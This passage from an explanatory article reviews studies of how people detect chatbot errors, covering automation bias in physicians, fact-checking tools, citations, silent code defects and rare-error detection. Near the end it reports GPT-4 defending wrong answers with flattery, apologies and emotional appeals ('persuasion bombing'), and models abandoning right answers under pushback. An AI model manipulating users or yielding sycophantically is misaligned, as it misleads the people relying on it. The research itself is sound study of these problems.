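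People who saw highlighted words agreed with the model more often than people who saw no uncertainty information. People who saw a score for each step checked outside sources less, apparently because they consulted the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

Highlighting can mislead because, according to *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), it reflects the model's uncertainty about words rather than meaning. A model may give "large" and "big" similar probabilities, so that the chosen word is marked in red, yet give a false date a high probability. A reader who checked only the red words would then look up a harmless word choice and might assume the unmarked date was correct.

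Earlier results were more favourable, including one in which highlighting reduced over-reliance during information searches. But Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting reduced over-reliance and also made people reject more correct answers, so it may have made them more doubtful of answers in general.

### Althea and the trouble with being helped

Churina and colleagues built Althea, an AI system that helps people check claims, and tested whether its users learned to check claims without it. They randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. The *guided* group used Althea to examine a claim's source, existing fact-checks and the evidence on each side, updating their own judgement as they went. The *summary* group read a ready-made verdict with supporting sources. A control group read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited another 321 people for a *self-search*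 group, who checked a claim without Althea.

Participants judged whether news claims and rumours were supported, were refuted or lacked enough evidence. Ten days later, those who returned judged new claims without Althea.

| Group | Correct straight afterwards | Correct on new claims after ten days | Returned after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by Althea | 84% | 59% | 75% |
| Summary verdict | 84% | 61% | 71% |
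| Self-search | 73% | 77% | 46% |
| Unrelated news | 59% | 61% | 67% |

Althea helped people a great deal while they had it, but ten days later, its users did no better on new claims than people who had read unrelated news. Even on claims they had already checked with Althea, their accuracy fell from about 85% to 58%. Leading people through the steps worked no better than giving them the verdict. The randomized comparison supports all these findings, which give reason to doubt that an AI fact-checker will teach people to check facts. The month-long chatbot study described earlier was no more encouraging.

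Whether self-search works is much less certain. Churina and colleagues conclude that unaided practice is more likely to produce lasting improvement, but they recruited this group separately, and fewer than half of its members returned. Those who did may have been the most motivated or the best at the task. The researchers report that the group still performed better after a worst-case adjustment for dropout, but that adjustment can't correct for differences that existed from the start.

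The instructions make it harder to believe that training produced this result. The researchers describe self-search as following Althea's steps without its help, but the on-screen instructions told participants to use whatever websites, tools or strategies they normally would. That teaches very little, so it would be surprising if one session of ordinary searching improved people's judgement of unrelated claims by 16 percentage points. The researchers also didn't log what the self-search group consulted.

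The scores combine true, false and mixed claims, so they can't show whether people distinguished true claims from false ones or simply doubted more claims overall. The claims also came from people, not chatbots. Professional fact-checks were already available for nearly all of them, but there won't be one for a new chatbot mistake about, for example, someone's medicine.

### When the search result is also written by a model

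An outside source is useful only if it is independent of the chatbot. Someone who leaves ChatGPT to search Google may read only the AI-written summary at the top of the results, and so compare one model's output with another's. The pages listed below the summary may also be AI-written.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the cited pages through a program that detects AI-written text. The program classified about 16% of the sources as AI-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment. AI-written pages can be accurate and the detector can make mistakes, so this figure doesn't measure how many sources were wrong. But it means that readers who follow a chatbot's links will sometimes be checking its answer against other AI-written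 text.

Comparing two chatbots' answers exposes some kinds of error better than others. If one model has guessed a birthday, another will probably guess a different one, and the contradiction will alert the reader. But if the error is a popular misconception, both models may have learned it from the same websites, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

When two tools contradict each other, the reader still can't tell from that alone which one to believe. When Churina and colleagues compared several tools, Perplexity judged a viral hoax to be true, while ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Althea correctly rejected it. Someone who checked ChatGPT's answer against Perplexity's might have abandoned the correct one.

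For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to ask chatbots 30 questions about recent false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". But NewsGuard had already documented these stories, so reliable information about them was probably easier to find than it would be for an obscure mistake.

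A guide from the University of Geneva advises readers to compare a chatbot's answer with credible sources that aren't AI-generated. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because a web page rarely reveals who or what wrote it. Tracing the claim to its origin, such as a report, a law or data, is more practical. Common Sense Education takes this approach, letting students use AI to look for sources and counterevidence as long as they confirm what it finds in the original. In the example about stairs, many AI-written pages might repeat the supposed recommendation, but a reader who opens the World Health Organization's report can see that it isn't there. If a claim leads only to pages that cite each other, the reader should treat it as unconfirmed rather than false.

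## Where trained people still miss errors

Physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training still did worse at diagnosis when ChatGPT gave them wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues published the trial in NEJM AI in 2026, after a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had far more AI training than people in the trials of warnings and short lessons, and they also knew the subject. This suggests that a course alone isn't enough to protect anyone from a chatbot's errors.

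### Forty-four trained physicians

The physicians worked in Pakistan. Their training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In summer 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could read GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them, and could also use conventional diagnostic resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to get unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to get recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

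About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). For first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points overall and 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis.

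The overall score doesn't show what share of the errors physicians missed. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible alternative diagnoses, for evidence on each side and for sensible next steps, so a physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis could still score well on the rest of the case.

The trial can't show that the training failed, either, because everyone was trained and the researchers randomized only the errors. The 14-point loss measures how vulnerable physicians remained after training, not how much the training helped. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented nearly half of the damage, but if they would have lost 14, it prevented none. To find out, researchers would have to train a random half of the physicians, then give flawed advice to a random half of each group.

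The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. On the three flawed cases, one group had bad advice and the other usually had good advice, so the gap between their scores combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Physicians working alone might have scored anywhere between the two groups, or below both.

### What this implies for people without medical knowledge

People who aren't doctors would probably catch fewer of these errors. A physician can compare a recommendation with the patient's symptoms and with years of experience, while most patients can judge only whether it sounds right.

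Research on radiologists supports this guess. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists handled wrong suggestions much better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

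Yet laypeople's diagnostic scores might fall by less than the physicians' did, because laypeople would get fewer diagnoses right to begin with. A physician who follows a wrong recommendation may give up a diagnosis they would have got right. A layperson who had no idea what was wrong may come to believe something false, but both answers score zero on a test that counts correct diagnoses. A trial with laypeople would therefore need to record how often they accepted false advice as well as how many diagnoses they got right.

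Second-year medical students are somewhere between the two. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 of them a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and the weakest students gained most. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the chatbot as more influential than the rest did. They seem to have known that it had changed their minds without knowing whether it had helped. The exercise had no control group, so it can't show whether the lecture made any difference.

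### Consultants who got a lesson by chance

An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did randomly assign who received a lesson. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 373 of the firm's consultants had to advise a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They were given a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the accompanying interview notes changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4, the leading model in spring 2023, would get it wrong at first.

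Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 after a lesson of about 30 minutes. In the lesson, which BCG describes as "tell, show, and do", consultants learned good practice, saw it applied to an example and tried it on a task they had just finished. They also saw GPT-4 fail at reasoning and were warned not to rely on it heavily for this kind of problem.

| | Right brand | Average time |
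|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and the lesson | 60% | 26 minutes |

The consultants who got the lesson did worst, but the gap between them and the group with GPT-4 alone was not significant at the 5% level (p was between 0.08 and 0.10). The published averages imply a 95% confidence interval from about one point better to 22 points worse, so the lesson may have done no harm but is very unlikely to have helped much.

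BCG wonders whether the lesson made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Trained consultants may instead have handed more of the work to it, which would fit how long they took. The lesson mostly taught people how to use GPT-4 well. On creative tasks that suited the model, other consultants who had a lesson did slightly better than those who had only the model (5.86 against 5.68 out of 10). A course that combines tips on using a chatbot with a warning about it may increase people's use of the chatbot more than their caution.

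The brand task can't show whether the lesson changed people's ability to tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones, because GPT-4's first answer was meant to be wrong for every participant. If the lesson made people more willing to accept whatever GPT-4 told them, it would have helped them on a similar problem that GPT-4 got right.

### Traffic lights from other models

A warning can also appear alongside the answer. In a follow-up to the physician trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The other gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average output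 of three models from different families.

The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This trial used different physicians and a newer model than the first, and had no group with error-free advice, so its result cannot show how much of the 14-point loss in the first trial the cues would have undone. The average gain also does not show which cue helped, or whether physicians improved by rejecting bad advice or by accepting good advice more readily.

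Everyone in the trial had taken a course, so the result shows that such cues can add something to training, not that they work better than it. A direct comparison would need four groups: one with training, one with cues, one with both and one with neither.

Cues are likely to help where courses don't, because a red light flags a particular answer, whereas a course can only describe the kinds of answer that tend to be wrong. The physician also doesn't have to remember anything, and the other models do some of the checking.

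But the physician then depends on those models, and a false answer would get a green light if all three shared the same misconception. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that human readers and language models both had more trouble spotting a missing premise in a chain of reasoning than a contradiction or a fabrication. A model that checks another model's work may therefore miss some of the errors that the reader misses. The benefit may also end when the tool is gone, as it seems to have for users of the fact-checking system Althea.

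### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citing sources can make a false answer harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and shows the medical texts it used. Forty-six physicians first answered each question without CORA. They then saw its answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and kept or changed their own.

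The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
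| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer about two-thirds of the time when a wrong answer seemed to have support. Chanda and colleagues explain that a text can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question. These physicians opened the source and asked whether it backed the claim, as courses on checking recommend, and some still chose the wrong answer.

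The contrast between 92% and 35% rests on only 48 decisions, and nobody randomized citation quality. Physicians also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to see the citations as supportive and to switch answers, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. The study had no version of CORA without citations, so it can't show whether the citations did more good than harm.

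### Errors that nothing flags

People often miss an error because they check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed this in 36 people who could program in Python. Each person used an AI agent to write code for six small tasks. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The participants had not taken a course on spotting AI errors, but their instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

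One task was to add up a member's charges, and the code silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this defect. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should come to zero.

People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory checks, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. But in 23 cases they did something general, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 they tested something the task actually required, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. People misread that evidence five times, and four times they saw the problem but failed to fix it.

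People usually didn't suspect that they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a success. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

A false claim can pass a check that the chatbot's citation exists, so this check has much the same weakness as running the supplied example. This makes surveys of checking hard to interpret, because people who rely on such checks can truthfully say they check, as the programmers could have. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans in which most knew AI makes mistakes and many said they checked its output.

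Small errors are also easier to miss than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

### After a visible failure

Seeing an AI fail might make people more careful with its next answer. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people look harder and that a single success relaxed them again.

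This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The 11 attempts came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with 8% of people fixing the defect in one and 75% in another. The difference remained significant after an adjustment for task difficulty (p = 0.020), but the researchers call it suggestive.

The 9% figure is also odd, because people fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure made people more careful only briefly, the rate should have returned to about 39%. Perhaps a success after a failure makes people especially trusting, but with so few attempts, much of the drop could be chance.

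The programmers improved over the session. After the first three tasks they saw which of their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks no more often than before, but more of those checks tested what mattered, and the programmers read the results more accurately. Their confidence hardly changed. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from practice or from seeing which solutions had worked.

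### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Errors were common in most of these trials. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set given to physicians were wrong, and the first version of the code was wrong in four of the six programming tasks. People have much less reason to stay alert when a chatbot makes few mistakes.

Psychologists know this problem from research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a knife in X-ray images of luggage. When few bags contain a knife, people miss a larger share of the knives (the *prevalence effect*). *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises related research showing that people who monitor a system for a rare signal detect it less well as it becomes rarer and as the watch gets longer.

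A shift in criterion explains part of the effect. Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless, so they want stronger evidence before they stop it. They may also spend less time looking.

Rare errors would cause trouble even for a reader who stayed equally alert throughout. Suppose a reader rejects half of the false answers and a fifth of the true ones (a d′ of 0.84), like the untrained students in the invented North and South classes. They read 1,000 answers from a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, then 1,000 from one that is wrong 2% of the time.

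| | 20% of answers false | 2% of answers false |
|---|---|---|
| False answers rejected | 100 of 200 | 10 of 20 |
| False answers accepted | 100 | 10 |
| True answers rejected | 160 of 800 | 196 of 980 |
| Share of rejected answers that were false | 100 of 260 (38%) | 10 of 206 (5%) |
| Share of accepted answers that were false | 100 of 740 (14%) | 10 of 794 (1.3%) |

The reader has the same discernment in both columns, but 19 out of 20 answers they reject from the better chatbot are true. They judge 79% of its answers correctly, while someone who accepted every answer would judge 98% correctly.

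A sensible reader who noticed this would become less suspicious. If they rejected only 2% of true answers, then with the same d′ of 0.84 they would reject about 11% of false ones, or roughly two of the 20. Their overall accuracy would still rise from 79% to 96%. So part of what looks like complacency may be a reasonable response to a reliable chatbot, although it is a bad response when a missed error is about something like a drug dose.

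Better training also helps less when the chatbot makes fewer errors. North's course raised the share of false answers rejected from 50% to 70% and didn't change the share of true answers rejected. If the reader took it, they would catch 40 more errors in every 1,000 answers from the worse chatbot. With the better one, they would catch four more and still wrongly reject 196 true answers.

Readers do better if they check the answers they doubt instead of rejecting them, because a false suspicion then wastes time but doesn't lose them a good answer. At two minutes a check, 260 checks would take almost nine hours and find 100 errors, or about one every five minutes. With the better chatbot, 206 checks would take almost seven hours and find ten, or one every 41 minutes. When errors are this rare, doubt is a poor guide to what to check, which strengthens the case for choosing which answers to check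 by their importance.

Leading models still guess on many hard expert questions, so the 2% figure may not hold for a particular use. The trials described here also did not test whether trained people miss a larger share of chatbot errors as the errors become rarer. If the prevalence effect applies to chatbots, a course tested on a quiz with half the answers wrong will work less well in daily life than the quiz results suggest.

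### When the model argues back

A reader who suspects an error may ask the chatbot to defend its answer. Randazzo and colleagues studied consultants who did this in the brand task. According to Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, they analysed the conversations of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output.

When consultants challenged GPT-4's conclusion, its replies usually defended it, and further challenges brought more intense persuasion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The first replies added statistics and other information supporting the recommendation. If the consultant pressed on, the replies contained apologies, flattery and promises to be thorough, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more questions, they combined appeals to GPT-4's credibility, to logic and to the consultant's feelings. A reply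 might include "You are correct in your assessment" and still recommend the same brand.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants in the study at 244, which is also the number who had GPT-4 in the brand task. The 72 are probably those of the 244 who tried to validate its answers. If so, about 70% didn't try.

The name makes the behaviour sound more deliberate than the evidence shows. Asking for a justification invites arguments for the answer, and GPT-4 supplied them. Consultants also chose how hard to push, so we can't tell from the study whether pushing harder caused each change in the replies. The education technologist Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 is an old model and doubts that the business problem has one correct answer. If he is right about the problem, some of what the researchers saw as stubbornness was a reasonable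 defence of a different view.

The figures describe GPT-4's replies and don't measure how many consultants gave in to them, though other experiments suggest that many would. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot told to argue for a wrong answer could talk people out of correct answers they had felt sure about.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and give up a right answer. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered multiple-choice questions and was then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Its replies were limited to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). The model dropped 12.4% of its right answers when it finished its reply within that limit, and 38.7% when it ran out of space. Some models' replies open with "You're right" or an apology but keep the original answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites earlier work in which models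 held on to wrong answers or abandoned right ones only because the user objected.

A reader who asks "Are you sure?" therefore learns little from the reply. A model may repeat its answer whether it is right or wrong, and it may change its answer either to correct an error or just to agree with the reader. Someone who took every change as proof of an error would sometimes replace a true answer with a false one.

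The persuasion researchers recommend teaching employees to recognise these tactics, ask for neutral replies and check facts outside the chat, and using separate models as critics. Their study didn't test any of this. Lessons on recognising tactics could easily make people doubt true answers too, since a model may defend those in the same way. Checking facts outside the chat is more likely to separate true answers from false ones. The consultants could have done this without a search engine, since the interview notes supplied with the task contained the details that changed the answer.
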